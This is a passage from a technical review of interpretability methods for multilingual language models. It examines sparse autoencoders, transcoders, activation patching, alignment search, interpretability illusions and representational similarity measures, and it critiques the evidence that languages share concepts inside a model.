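A calculation shows how large the second effect could be. Suppose a short text activates 40 features in each language and 10 of them are the same, so the overlap is 10/70, or 14%. In a longer text, 60 more features for position and punctuation become active in both languages, and the overlap rises to 70/130, or 54%, although the languages share no more meaning-related features than before. Two unrelated texts of the same length would also share those 60 features, giving an overlap of 60/140, or 43%. Comparing translations with unrelated texts of equal length would therefore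 show how much of the overlap comes from meaning.

Attribution with minimal pairs would filter out most position features, just as it filters out language identity, because a position feature usually has the same value in "The man" and "The men".

### Cross-layer transcoders and attribution graphs

A sparse autoencoder at layer 16 describes the activation at one point in the model, and it can't show how the model gets from one feature to the next. In *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, Harrasse, Draye and colleagues follow features from the prompt to the output word. A transcoder has sparse features like an autoencoder, but it learns to predict what an MLP will produce from what goes into it. In a cross-layer transcoder, a feature that reads from one layer can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones:

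$$z_\ell = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell), \qquad \hat{m}_{\ell'} = \sum_{\ell \le \ell'} D_{\ell \to \ell'}\, z_\ell + c_{\ell'}$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the input to the MLP at layer $\ell$, $z_\ell$ holds the feature activations and $\hat{m}_{\ell'}$ is the predicted output of the MLP at layer $\ell'$. The learned matrices $D_{\ell \to \ell'}$ determine what each feature adds at each layer, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero.

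An attribution graph connects these features. To measure the strength of a connection, the researchers pass the vector that one feature writes forward to a later layer and compute its component along the direction that the later feature reads. As in relevance propagation, they treat attention weights and other nonlinear parts as constants. They then keep the features that together account for 80% of the effect on the final logit. The graph therefore explains the model's choice of a word, whereas Brinkmann and colleagues' scores explain a probe.

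To find out whether sharing depends on English, Harrasse and colleagues trained their own models on English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese. English made up 20%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the text, with the rest divided equally among the other four languages. They trained a 12-layer and a 4-layer model on each mixture, as well as a 12-layer model with no English. All the models used tokenizers trained on equal amounts of each language, so differences between mixtures could not come from how the tokenizer split words.

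They measured how multilingual a feature is by counting the text samples in each language that activate it. If $p_l$ is the share of these samples in language $l$, the score is

$$H = -\frac{1}{\log 5}\sum_{l=1}^{5} p_l \log p_l$$

A feature active in only one language scores 0, and one equally active in all five scores 1. The values in between are less intuitive. A feature split equally between two languages scores 0.43, which is lower than the 0.48 for a feature with 80% of its activity in English and 5% in each of the other four languages.

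In the 12-layer models, the average score was low in the first layers, rose in the middle and fell again towards the output. This happened with every mixture, and in the model without English the score peaked in layers 5 and 6. The graphs for individual prompts had a similar structure. For a prompt that named the seasons and ended in "are the four", the middle layers contained groups of features that were active in several languages, while the early and late groups were more specific to one language. For determiners such as "the", most features were language-specific throughout.

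A model can develop features that are active in many languages even if no language dominates its training data. It is less certain that these features represent shared concepts, because a feature that responds to commas would score close to 1. The researchers also weighted each score by how often the feature is active, so common features like this one have more influence on the average. The graphs are better evidence because every feature in them contributes to the predicted word, but they cover only selected prompts.

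Harrasse and colleagues call the shared space "a fundamental architectural property", which goes further than their results. The 4-layer models did not have the rise and fall, and they suggest that the pattern develops only in models above a certain size. But they trained the small models on simple children's stories and the large ones on web text, so the difference could also come from the data.

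They also tested features that are active in the last layers on most text in one language. Switching off these features for one language and adding those of another made words in the second language much more likely, although getting exactly the right word usually took further changes. This is evidence that the features control the language of the output. The result is consistent with a model that represents a meaning in shared features and then chooses a word in the right language, but the experiment doesn't test the shared features.

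Harrasse and colleagues report that between 77% and 84% of the features specific to another language are also specific to English, depending on the training mixture. But they define a feature as specific to a language if at least half of the samples that activate it are in that language. A feature can then be specific to two languages only if exactly half of those samples are in each, which should almost never happen. The calculation must have differed from the printed definition, so these percentages can't be used as evidence of sharing.

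### Features in untrained models

To check that their features represent the intended concept, Brinkmann and colleagues inspected some of them by hand and found many meaningful in several languages. But a feature can look meaningful even when the model has learned nothing. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reports that features from trained and untrained models can score similarly on such metrics, which typically test how well a short description of a feature predicts where it is active. An untrained model still gives each token its own vector, so an autoencoder can find features that respond to particular words, and these are easy to describe.

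The objection is weaker against overlap between languages. In an untrained model, the vectors for "dogs" and "chiens" are unrelated, so there is no reason for the two words to activate the same feature. The exceptions are names, numerals and other tokens that occur in both languages. Languages with different scripts share fewer such tokens, so overlap between them in a trained model is harder to dismiss this way. A researcher can measure how much overlap arises in an untrained model by training an autoencoder on an untrained copy and repeating the whole comparison.

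### Features that change between training runs

More seriously, the features depend partly on chance. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders that differed only in their random initial weights. For an MLP in Llama 3 8B, with a dictionary of about 131,000 features, only 30% of the features were the same in different runs. They found similar instability in three models and several autoencoder designs, although autoencoders trained with a penalty like the one in the formula above were more stable than a popular alternative. They conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up activations, not a complete list of the features the model uses.

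Retraining a dictionary can change the count of features shared between languages, even when both languages use the same dictionary. Suppose a model represents plural in two dimensions, with English and French plurals at slightly different angles. One training run might produce a single feature between the two angles, which is active in both languages. Another might produce one feature for each angle. The first dictionary would show complete overlap and the second none, although the model is the same.

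Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) offer a partial answer in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They estimated the probability that each feature would reappear in an independent training run. The stable features carried most of the information needed to reconstruct activations and predict words. Unstable features had little effect individually, and most responded to rare surface forms. They also found, in a synthetic model with known features, that different runs could recover the same small subspace, such as a plane, but divide it into different features, as happens in the English and French example.

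Features with a strong effect on the output are therefore more likely to reappear, which makes lists of the top 32 more trustworthy. Features that seem to belong to one language are more of a concern, because rare surface forms usually occur in only one language. Unstable features may therefore make up a large part of the language-specific group and lower the measured overlap. Repeating the count with several independently trained dictionaries would show how much it varies. Comparing the subspaces that the features span in each language would depend even less on how a particular run divided those subspaces into features.

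### Dictionaries trained mostly on English

Brinkmann and colleagues trained their autoencoders on 250 million tokens of the Pile, a text collection that is mostly English. An autoencoder is unlikely to learn features that rarely occur in its training text, so theirs may lack features that matter only in other languages.

A dictionary that lacks some of the features used only in Chinese could inflate the measured overlap between English and Chinese. Suppose a model uses 10 features for plural in English and 10 in Chinese, and 5 of them are the same. The true overlap is 5/15, or 33%. If the dictionary has all 10 English features but only the 5 Chinese ones that English also uses, the measured overlap is 5/10, or 50%. The measured overlap can also be too low, because a feature learned mostly from English may fail to activate when the same meaning appears in another language, as Karne found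 with Serbian.

Brinkmann and colleagues checked how well the Llama autoencoder works in other languages by putting its reconstructions into the model in place of the real activations. They measured the prediction error, or loss, and calculated

$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{L_{\text{reconstructed}} - L_{\text{zero}}}{L_{\text{original}} - L_{\text{zero}}}$$

where $L_{\text{zero}}$ is the loss after setting the activations to zero. A perfect reconstruction scores 1. The result was 0.93 for English and French, 0.90 for German, 0.85 for Turkish and 0.81 for Chinese. The autoencoder therefore works reasonably well in all of these languages, but the part it fails to recover is about two and a half times as large in Chinese as in English. A concept that affects Chinese output through this part would not appear in any list of features. Researchers can score the error term along with the features,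 as *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* does for English, and compare its share of the total between languages.

Training the dictionary on equal amounts of each language addresses the problem more directly. Harrasse and colleagues trained their transcoders this way and still found multilingual features in the middle layers. This suggests that such features are not simply a product of English-heavy dictionaries, although the researchers' own models are far smaller than Llama-3-8B and they did not study the same grammatical concepts.

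### Neurons as an alternative

Untrained models, unstable features and English-heavy dictionaries are less of a problem if researchers can do without a dictionary. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* reopens this possibility with tests on English subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. Earlier comparisons between neurons and sparse features used the numbers in an MLP's output as the neurons. The paper instead uses the numbers inside the MLP, just before the final matrix that produces the output. The MLP applies a nonlinear function to each of these inner numbers separately, which gives a reason to expect concepts to line up with individual numbers.

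Circuits built from the inner neurons needed about a hundredth as many units as circuits built from MLP outputs. When the researchers also replaced integrated gradients with relevance propagation, about 200 neurons were enough to reproduce the model's choice of verb almost perfectly, and removing them eliminated almost all of its preference for the right form. Sparse features from MLP outputs did no better.

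Neurons are part of the model, so they are the same in every analysis and do not depend on a second set of training texts. But even a small circuit can consist of neurons that each respond to several unrelated things.

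## Interventions as the check on both methods

Researchers can test directly for a common causal role by intervening on a representation found in one language and checking whether it controls the model's behaviour in another. Neither probe transfer nor common units establishes such a role.

Some studies do not run this test. They patch within each language and then compare which units mattered, so they provide evidence for shared units but not for a shared causal role.

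### Patching attention heads in 29 languages

*Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar* used interventions on six models from five families. The researchers gave each model prompts such as "Conjugation of the verb speak in present tense: he", translated into each language. They then ran a contrasting prompt, for example with "I" in place of "he", and replaced the output of one attention head with its output from the "he" prompt. Repeating this for every head showed which heads help restore "speaks".

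They measured this recovery in two ways. Let $L$ be a logit and $\Delta$ the logit of "speaks" minus the logit of "speak". The subscripts show which pronoun was in the prompt, or that the run was patched:

$$M_{\text{target}} = L_{\text{patched}}(\text{speaks}) - L_{\text{I}}(\text{speaks}), \qquad M_{\text{pair}} = \frac{\Delta_{\text{patched}} - \Delta_{\text{I}}}{\Delta_{\text{he}} - \Delta_{\text{I}}}$$

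If patching a head raises the logits of "speaks" and "speak" by 1 each, the head's target-logit recovery is 1 but its minimal-pair recovery is 0, because the patch makes the verb more likely without favoring either ending.

To compare two languages, the researchers took the absolute values in each map and calculated the correlation between them. Among the 24 languages with full agreement, the average correlation for minimal-pair recovery was 0.59, ranging from 0.50 to 0.69 depending on the forms contrasted. The correlations for target-logit recovery were lower and more variable. The heads that select the ending are therefore more similar across languages than the heads that make a particular word likely, and a study that tracked only the target word would have underestimated the sharing.

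Some heads might matter for any prompt in this format, whatever the grammar. Chinese, Danish, Norwegian and Swedish help to rule this out, because their verbs keep the same form for every subject. By target-logit recovery, the maps for languages with agreement were much more similar to one another than to the maps for these four. The 0.59 from minimal-pair recovery has no such baseline, because that measure needs two different verb forms. Comparing the Spanish map for agreement with a French map for tense would provide one.

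Taking absolute values also hides the direction of an effect. A head that promotes the correct ending in Spanish and suppresses it in Finnish counts as having the same effect in both. To check whether shared heads do the same job, the researchers measured how much attention each one gave to the pronoun, the infinitive and the rest of the prompt. The average similarity between languages was 0.93, but this is weak evidence because almost any two heads will look alike when there are only three categories and about 70% of the attention goes to "the rest". Even the average profiles for languages with and without agreement, which the paper presents as clearly different, have a cosine similarity of 0.98.

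### Learning a direction in one language and testing it in another

Boguraev and colleagues did carry representations from one language to another. They used distributed alignment search, which learns a direction by optimising its effect on the output. It uses the swap from the first section, $b' = b + (s \cdot v - b \cdot v)\,v$, with $b$ from "The man near the cabinet" and $s$ from "The men near the cabinet". Gradient descent adjusts $v$, and nothing else, to minimise

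$$-\log p(\text{are} \mid b')$$

averaged over many pairs and both directions of the swap. Unlike a probe, the search learns which part of the activation to exchange so that the model changes its verb. To test an English direction in French, the researchers kept $v$ fixed and took both $b$ and $s$ from French sentences.

They trained a separate direction for each layer and position in four models with up to 3.4 billion parameters. Besides number agreement, they studied pronoun gender ("Mary lied because she") and a construction in which a question word replaces the object. "I know what she saw" can end there, but "I know that she saw" needs an object. The study covers fifteen languages, though not every construction works in every language.

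In all three constructions, directions transferred significantly better to other languages than to the two main controls. The random-label control uses the same sentences and the same swap, but measures the effect on unrelated words such as "dog" and "give" instead of "is" and "are". A direction that merely disrupted the model would probably affect these words too. The other control applies a direction to the wrong construction, for example a number direction to sentences about pronouns.

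A third test used the right grammar with new words, such as "has" and "have". Number directions passed it. For the missing-object construction, transfer to new words was not significantly better than for random labels at most positions. This may be partly because the researchers scored transfer by dividing the effect in the new language by the effect in the training language. For example, two directions that both have an effect of 4 in French score 0.8 and 0.4 if their effects in English, the training language, are 5 and 10. The missing-object directions had unusually large effects in their training languages, which lowered their scores. The test of this construction also included only seven languages, which makes a real difference harder to detect.

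Boguraev and colleagues then used a regression to see which languages share most, measuring the distance between two languages from a database of syntactic features. For each standard deviation of distance, the strength of transfer fell by 0.43 to 0.58 for number agreement, 0.32 to 0.50 for pronoun gender and 0.54 to 1.04 for missing objects, depending on the position in the sentence. All nine estimates were statistically significant.

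The cause is less certain, because languages with similar syntax also tend to share more tokens and more related words, and the researchers had too few languages to separate these influences. Shared tokens can't be the whole explanation, since directions also transferred between languages with different scripts. The regression covers every pairing of training and test languages. If this includes each language paired with itself, at a distance of zero, part of the effect reflects that directions work best in the language they were trained on.

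The amount of training text mattered less than the researchers had expected, at least for two constructions. They called a language a hub if its directions transferred well to other languages and theirs transferred well to it. In mGPT, the degree to which a language was a hub correlated only weakly with the amount of training text in that language for number agreement (0.23) and missing objects (0.20), but strongly for pronoun gender (0.72). These figures are imprecise because each construction covered only 7 to 13 languages.

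### Moving a whole concept into a translation prompt

In *When Meanings Meet*, Körner, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues (2026) studied word meanings by replacing entire activations. In their illustration, a model is translating the Estonian word for "skirt" into French. They replace the activation at the end of the Estonian word with an average from prompts that translate "mill" from Spanish into English and from Polish into Russian. The model answers "moulin", French for "mill". Neither Estonian nor French contributed to the average, so the model must be able to turn a meaning taken from other languages into the correct French word.

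They ran this test on 26 copies of EuroLLM-1.7B, a model trained mainly on European languages, saved at different points in its training. They used 256 pairs of nouns, with English, Russian and Chinese as the target languages. They replaced the activations from layer 10 onwards and counted an answer as correct only if the whole word matched, because "organ" and "organizer" may begin with the same token. The baseline was the model's ordinary accuracy when it translated the word for "mill" itself.

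For most language pairs, patching matched or beat this baseline from early in training. Körner and colleagues also patched in activations from prompts in which the model only had to copy an English word, to test whether the multilingual average works because it contains the English word and the model translates from there. The copying activations worked best when the output was English, but for Russian and Chinese the multilingual average did at least as well. Activations from the target prompt's language pair alone did no better than ordinary translation and sometimes worse, so the advantage seems to come from averaging over languages.

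Native speakers then classified the answers that did not match exactly. Many were close, such as "dress" for "skirt" or "drink" for "liquor". Partly correct answers were more common than completely wrong ones for every language pair, so exact matching underestimates how much of the meaning carried over.

In other examples, patching changed the task. The French word "avocat" can mean a lawyer or an avocado. The model wrote "avocado" without patching and the expected "attorney" with it. It also copied the French word "tour" unchanged into English without patching, but wrote "tower" with it. The average came from languages whose words for these concepts are unambiguous and do not look like English words, so the patch supplied information that the French word alone did not. The concept did carry over in these cases, but the improvement over the baseline does not measure how well the languages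 share it. Restricting the comparison to words with one main sense and no lookalike in the output language would remove this advantage.

Replacing the whole activation at a token position, in every layer from the tenth onwards, also gives little idea of where the concept is. The result is evidence that the activations at that position, taken together, have a common causal role across languages, while probes and attribution methods are used to identify particular directions or units within them.

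### Directions that open an unused pathway

A learned direction can change the output in the expected way without representing anything that the model normally uses. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, demonstrate this with a tiny network that copies its input $x$. Its three hidden units have the values $(x, 0, x)$, and its output is

$$y = 0 \cdot h_1 + 2 \cdot h_2 + 1 \cdot h_3$$

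Unit 1 varies with the input but has no effect on the output. Unit 2 could affect the output, but it is always zero. Only unit 3 contributes to the output.

A researcher can also swap along $v = (1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$, which leaves unit 3 unchanged, from an input of 5 into an input of 1. The two activations differ by (4, 0, 4), so the swap adds 2 to each of the first two units and turns (1, 0, 1) into (3, 2, 1). The output becomes 2×2 + 1 = 5, the same as if the researcher had swapped unit 3 instead.

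In the notation for comparing probes with attribution, swapping along $v$ changes the metric by about

$$(v \cdot \delta)(g \cdot v)$$

The first factor requires that the activation differs between the two inputs along $v$, and the second requires that the output responds to $v$. Here the difference comes from unit 1 and the response from unit 2. Attribution would score both units zero, because neither has both properties. Such a direction could even transfer from English to French if unit 1 responded to number in both languages and unit 2 could change the verb in both.

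Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in GPT-2 Small, using the John-and-Mary sentences. They used distributed alignment search to look for a direction that encodes which of the two names comes first. They ran one search on the hidden neurons of the layer 8 MLP, which contributes little to this task according to earlier work. The MLP's output matrix maps 3,072 neuron activations to 768 numbers, so at least three quarters of the dimensions cannot affect the output. They ran the other search on the residual stream after the same layer. The table shows how much of the model's preference for the correct name disappeared. Values above 100% mean that the model preferred the wrong name on average.

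| What the researchers replaced | MLP | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Only the part that later components read | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| Only the part that they ignore | 0% | 13.9% |
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

The MLP direction loses most of its effect when the part that later components ignore is removed, and replacing the whole MLP activation does not reproduce the effect at all. The residual-stream direction passes both tests, with "later components" here meaning the three attention heads that do most of the name copying.

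Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), a group that includes the developers of distributed alignment search, dispute this interpretation in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They argue that real activations vary partly along directions that later components ignore, so a faithful direction can also have an ignored part. In the tiny network, removing that part from unit 3's direction and repeating the swap gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5. This test would therefore classify unit 3 as an illusion, even though it is the only unit that carries the signal.

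This result depends on the length of the vector. Removing the ignored part makes the vector shorter, but Makelov and colleagues define patching for vectors of length 1. If we rescale it to length 1, the output is 5 and unit 3 passes, but so does the misleading direction. The output depends only on the activation's component along (0, 2, 1), and every direction that affects the output reduces to this one once the ignored part is removed. We therefore cannot use the tiny network to tell whether the test separates good directions from bad ones.

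Comparing a direction with the whole activation avoids this problem, because it doesn't require splitting the vector. But if a component also carries the concept by a genuine route, replacing the whole activation will work, and the comparison will miss the misleading direction. If replacing the whole activation has no effect, that could also mean that the MLP contains two representations that normally cancel each other out. Makelov and colleagues consider this possible but unlikely to be so common.

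Wu and colleagues also point out that the MLP direction changed the model's answer in at most 4.2% of cases, which they regard as a failure to find any structure. Makelov and colleagues argue that a component that removes half of the model's preference still matters, because three such components together would reverse it. In a separate experiment on facts such as the location of the Eiffel Tower, directions with the same problem did change the answer. A high success rate therefore does not rule out the problem, although a low one is a warning sign.

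The two groups agree that such directions will be common in MLPs but disagree about whether to call them illusions. A claim about shared concepts depends on whether the model normally uses the route in both languages. Boguraev and colleagues searched in the residual stream, where this problem is less likely because everything the model computes at a token position passes through it. Replacing the whole activation in each language would still be a useful check.

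### Unusual activations and flexible searches

In the tiny network, the swap gave unit 2 a value of 2, which no input can produce. Something similar happened in GPT-2, where the output of the layer-8 MLP normally hardly depended on the order of the names. After patching, it depended on the order strongly and in the opposite direction. A model's response to activations that never occur in ordinary text may reveal little about how it processes ordinary text.

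The designs differ in how much they risk this. Brinkmann and colleagues often had to push features beyond their natural range to change a translation. The averages in *When Meanings Meet* combine many language pairs, so no single prompt would produce them. A swap uses values from real sentences but can still combine them in ways no real sentence does. A researcher can compare the altered activations with those from ordinary text in the same language, both along $v$ and in the components that follow. With steering, the researcher can also check whether the effect begins within the natural range and whether it is stronger than the effect of random directions of the same size, a comparison Rahbar made.

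The search can also be too flexible. Makelov and colleagues replaced the MLP's weights with random ones and still found a direction with an even stronger effect than the original. The random MLP contained nothing learned, so the effect came from the rest of the model and from the search. They also found that the search overfits when the training sentences contain only a few names.

Testing on new words, as Boguraev and colleagues did with "has" and "have", guards against overfitting. A stricter control would repeat the search with random weights or arbitrary labels and measure how large an effect it can produce. Their random-label test differs because they trained each direction on real verbs and only measured its effect on "dog" and "give". Hewitt and Liang, by contrast, train probes on the random labels in their control task. As with probes, testing in a second language also gives some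 protection against overfitting.

### Backup components

The errors described so far make a representation look more important than it is, but ablation can also make one look less important than it is. Makelov and colleagues mention findings by McGrath and others that some normally inactive components take over when another component is removed.

Suppose an attention head adds 2 to the lead of "are" over "is" in English, and 2 to the lead of the corresponding plural verb in French. When a researcher removes the head in English, a second head that had been inactive adds 1.8, so the lead falls by only 0.2. If French has no such backup, removing the head lowers the French lead by the full 2. The researcher would wrongly conclude that only French uses the head.

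The control is to remove the first head while holding the second at its value from the normal run. The lead then falls by 2 in English as well. Removing both heads together would also reveal the backup. Holding every later component fixed would be too strict a control, because the first head may normally affect the verb through some of them.

Attribution could be more informative than exact patching here. The gradient describes small changes, and a small change in the first head may not activate the backup. If it doesn't, attribution patching would estimate an effect of −2, the head's normal contribution, while exact patching gives −0.2.

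### How far an intervention can serve as a reference

Exact patching is the natural check on attribution scores, provided both use the same units, sentence pairs and metric. The backup example shows that the two can disagree without the attribution score being wrong. Patching several units at once, or patching only part of the way towards the new value, can help find the cause of a disagreement.

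An intervention is a less complete test of a probe. If swapping along an English probe's direction leaves the French verb unchanged, that doesn't refute the probe's evidence that French activations contain the information. It is also only weak evidence against a common causal role, since the researcher may have chosen the wrong layer or position, or the model may represent the concept in more than one dimension.

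Successful interventions are more informative, especially when the altered values come from real sentences in the second language. The researcher also needs to show that the edit works in the first language, does not affect unrelated words and constructions, and has an effect consistent with replacing the whole activation. Boguraev and colleagues meet most of these conditions for number agreement, so their study is stronger evidence of a common causal role than similar maps of attention heads. But the study tests directions trained to change the output, so it does not show whether directions or features found in other ways would pass the same test, and some features that recur across languages do not.

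## Shared activation patterns tested by intervention

Many claims about shared concepts rest only on patterns in the activations, such as the same feature being active in several languages or translated sentences having similarly arranged activations. These patterns are different evidence from probe transfer. A probe for plural can transfer only if plural and singular activations differ in both languages, but a feature can be active in every English and French sentence without its activation differing between plural and singular. In the notation used for comparing methods, its $\delta_i$ is then zero in both languages, and so is its average attribution score. Researchers have used interventions to test how often such patterns reflect something the model uses.

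### Features that recur across translation settings

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Recurrence Is Not Enough*, looked for sparse features that make a model start translating. They extended a method by Wu, Liu and colleagues, who had used only English prompts and translations from English. They studied Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 3 4B, two small Google models with public dictionaries of about 16,000 features per layer.

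They searched in four translation settings: English to Chinese with an English instruction, Chinese to English with a Chinese instruction, and Chinese to Japanese with an instruction in either Chinese or English. In each setting they ran 98 examples and recorded the features at three positions: just before the source text, at the name of the target language, and at the end of the translation. At each position they kept up to 50 features that were active in more than 60% of cases, with a mean activation above 10. They then removed each feature and measured how the activation at the last token changed. A feature passed if at least 95% of the variation in these changes lay along a single direction.

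Depending on the setting, 42 to 83 features passed in Gemma 2 and 45 to 206 passed in Gemma 3. In each model, 22 features passed in all four settings, and the matching counts are a coincidence.

Nguyen and colleagues tested these 22 features on 862 other examples. They either doubled each feature's activation at the last token of the prompt or set it to zero, and scored the translations with COMET, a neural network trained to rate translation quality. Doubling a feature that starts translation should raise the score, and setting it to zero should lower it. The table shows the range over the four settings for the two features the researchers singled out and three others.

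| Feature | Change in COMET when doubled | Change in COMET when removed |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2, layer 10, no. 5717 | +2.33 to +5.22 | −5.85 to −0.49 |
| Gemma 2, layer 25, no. 348 | −19.72 to −1.96 | −12.07 to +2.96 |
| Gemma 3, layer 20, no. 2456 | +0.59 to +2.23 | −4.15 to −3.29 |
| Gemma 3, layer 18, no. 11066 | +0.58 to +0.95 | −1.95 to −0.46 |
| Gemma 3, layer 12, no. 273 | −6.41 to −1.39 | −19.72 to −10.49 |

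In Gemma 2, feature 5717 is the only one of the 22 with the expected sign in all eight tests. The result for Gemma 3 is less clear because six features besides 2456 also have the expected signs throughout, though their effects are mostly smaller. If the signs were random, each feature would have a 1 in 256 chance of matching all eight, and we would expect about 0.1 such features among 22. The tests are not independent because they reuse the same examples, but six is hard to attribute to chance.

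Feature 273 in Gemma 3 doesn't act as a translation switch, yet removing it does more damage than removing feature 2456 in every setting. The model may need it for any task. The count of one feature per model therefore includes only strong translation switches, and other features may also have consistent effects across languages.

Nguyen and colleagues conclude that recurrence overstates how well causal effects transfer between languages. But most of the 22 features lacked the expected effects even in the settings where the researchers had found the features, so they had no such effects to transfer. The study is better evidence that frequent activation is a poor guide to what a feature does in any language. The selection steps help explain why. None of them compares translation prompts with other prompts, so a feature that is active after any instruction could pass. The 95% test checks only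 the direction of a change, so a tiny but consistent change also passes.

A weak effect also doesn't prove that a feature is irrelevant. Nguyen and colleagues changed one feature at a time, but several features may work together. *Language Defaults Before Content*, another 2026 study of multilingual models, adds that null results with sparse features depend on the dictionary and on how well it reconstructs the activations.

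The researchers then tested only features 5717 and 2456 in 23 settings, which covered English, Chinese, Japanese, Arabic, Russian and Vietnamese and included the original four. In Gemma 2, doubling the feature raised COMET scores in all 23 settings, by 1.00 to 7.46 points, and removing it lowered them in all 23. In Gemma 3, doubling the feature raised scores in 22 settings and removing it lowered them in the same 22. The exception was Arabic to English with an Arabic instruction.

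The Gemma 3 gains depend on the metric. When Nguyen and colleagues scored the same outputs with chrF++, which measures overlap in characters and words, doubling the feature lowered the score in 10 of the 23 settings, and removing it still lowered the score in 22.

The feature in Gemma 2 seems to represent the task of translating, whatever the languages, and not the meaning of particular words. When asked to translate from English to Chinese, the model failed to produce Chinese text 36% of the time. Doubling the feature reduced the failure rate to 22%, and removing it raised the rate to 53%, often because the model commented on the text instead of translating it. Doubling the feature had little effect on summarising or on finding names, but the model was so poor at some of these tasks that the comparison is weak evidence that the feature is specific to translation.

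### What similar geometry implies

Other studies compare whole sets of activations. The usual measure is centred kernel alignment, or CKA. Let $X$ hold the activations for a list of English sentences, one per row, and $Y$ those for their French translations in the same order. After subtracting the mean from each column,

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X, Y) = \frac{\lVert Y^{\top}X \rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^{\top}X \rVert_F\ \lVert Y^{\top}Y \rVert_F}$$

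where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. This is the same as listing the dot products between all pairs of English sentences, doing the same in French, and calculating the cosine similarity of the two lists. The result is 1 if the sentences have the same arrangement in both languages, apart from a rotation and a change of overall scale.

Because CKA ignores rotations, it can be high even when a probe fails to transfer. Suppose only grammatical number varies, with English plurals and singulars at +1 and −1 along $v$ and French ones at +1 and −1 along an orthogonal direction $w$. CKA is 1, but an English probe is at chance in French. CKA can also be low when a probe transfers perfectly. Suppose one unit is +1 for plural and −1 for singular in both languages, and a second unit is +3 or −3 for reasons that are unrelated in the two languages. A probe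 that uses the first unit transfers perfectly, but CKA is 1/82, or about 0.01, because the second unit accounts for most of the variation.

CKA can also be well above zero when the rows of the two matrices don't correspond. In a separate experiment on brain recordings, Rahbar compared a matrix of 627 sentences and 128 dimensions with a copy whose rows he had shuffled, and CKA was 0.204. This is almost exactly the number of dimensions divided by the number of sentences, and the same pattern held for three other numbers of dimensions. A comparison between languages therefore needs a baseline in which the sentences are not translations of each other.

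In *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training*, Zhou, Salhan and colleagues (2026) compared small models each trained on a single language, using shuffled sentences as a baseline. In the last layer, CKA averaged 0.78 for translations and 0.17 for shuffled sentences. These models share no units, so high CKA cannot be evidence of shared units.

Zhou and colleagues used translated sentences to find a rotation from the English model's activations to the German model's. They then took an English activation from a question about a country's capital, rotated it and put it into the German model, which usually switched to the English model's answer. When two models have similar geometry, one can therefore use content from the other's activations, but only after researchers supply the rotation. A multilingual model does not necessarily apply such a rotation between English and French.

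*What if I ask in alia lingua?*, a 2025 study, reports that pairs of languages with more similar answers to multiple-choice questions tend to have more similar activations in two Qwen models. The study did not intervene on the activations, so the correlation does not show that similar activations cause similar answers.

### Training features to match across languages

In *Discovering Cross-Language Reasoning Invariance in LLMs with Geometry-Invariant Sparse Autoencoders*, Bogdanov and Huang (2026) tested whether making features more similar across languages also makes them more interchangeable. They had five models with 1.7 to 4 billion parameters work through school maths problems in English, German, French, Spanish, Russian and Chinese, writing out their reasoning. For each model, they kept only the problems it solved in all six languages, which left between 60 and 202.

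For each layer they trained two autoencoders that keep the 128 most active features and set the rest to zero. One only had to reconstruct the activations. The other, the geometry-invariant autoencoder, also had to give similar features to activations from the same problem. For activation $i$, the additional penalty is

$$-\log \frac{\sum_{j \in P_i} e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{k \neq i} e^{s_{ik}}}$$

where $P_i$ contains the other activations from the same problem, in any language, and $s_{ij}$ is ten times the cosine similarity of the features of $i$ and $j$. This training changes the dictionary but not the language model. Any increase in similarity is therefore a change in how the researchers describe the activations.

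They measured similarity by the CKA of the feature activations in two languages and by the Jaccard similarity of the features active in each language. Jaccard similarity is the intersection over union used earlier.

To test interchangeability, the researchers took the features active in both languages and replaced their values in one language with those from the other. They then measured how far this changed the model's predictions for the next token, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence

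$$D(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_t p(t)\,\log\frac{p(t)}{q(t)}$$

where $p(t)$ and $q(t)$ are the probabilities of token $t$ before and after the swap. If the probabilities of two possible tokens change from 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.6 and 0.4, the divergence is 0.23. Dividing by the number of swapped features gives the KL divergence per shared feature, about 0.0045 for 50 features. Bogdanov and Huang also subtract the divergence for swaps within one language, which is close to zero. A lower result means that the features are more interchangeable.

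| Model | Active features shared, ordinary autoencoder | Active features shared, geometry-invariant | Average gain in CKA | Layers with lower KL per feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 11–62% | 16–67% | +0.19 | 11 of 11 |
| Qwen3-4B | 13–51% | 24–69% | +0.23 | 14 of 14 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 4–6% | 1–17% | +0.57 | 7 of 17 |
| Phi-3-mini | 1–17% | 9–39% | +0.24 | 7 of 20 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 87–96% | 85–94% | +0.33 | 0 of 16 |

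CKA rose at almost every layer, but the features became more interchangeable at only half of them. Llama had the largest gains in CKA, yet at layer 17 its KL divergence per feature more than tripled. Greater geometric similarity therefore did not guarantee that swapping features would do less damage.

The positive results for Qwen also need some care because the figures give disruption per shared feature. Total disruption, which is that figure multiplied by the number of shared features, rose at 6 of the 25 Qwen layers, where the damage from a swap was spread over more features.

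Poorer reconstruction may also lower the divergence. The researchers leave the part of the activation that the autoencoder fails to reconstruct unchanged, so an autoencoder that reconstructs less of the activation also swaps less of it. In Qwen3-1.7B, the KL divergence per feature fell furthest at layers 16 and 19, to less than a tenth of its previous value. At these layers, the geometry-invariant autoencoder's reconstruction error was 3.2 and 4.2 times that of the ordinary one. Reporting how far each swap moves the activation would help separate the effect of greater interchangeability from that of a smaller edit.

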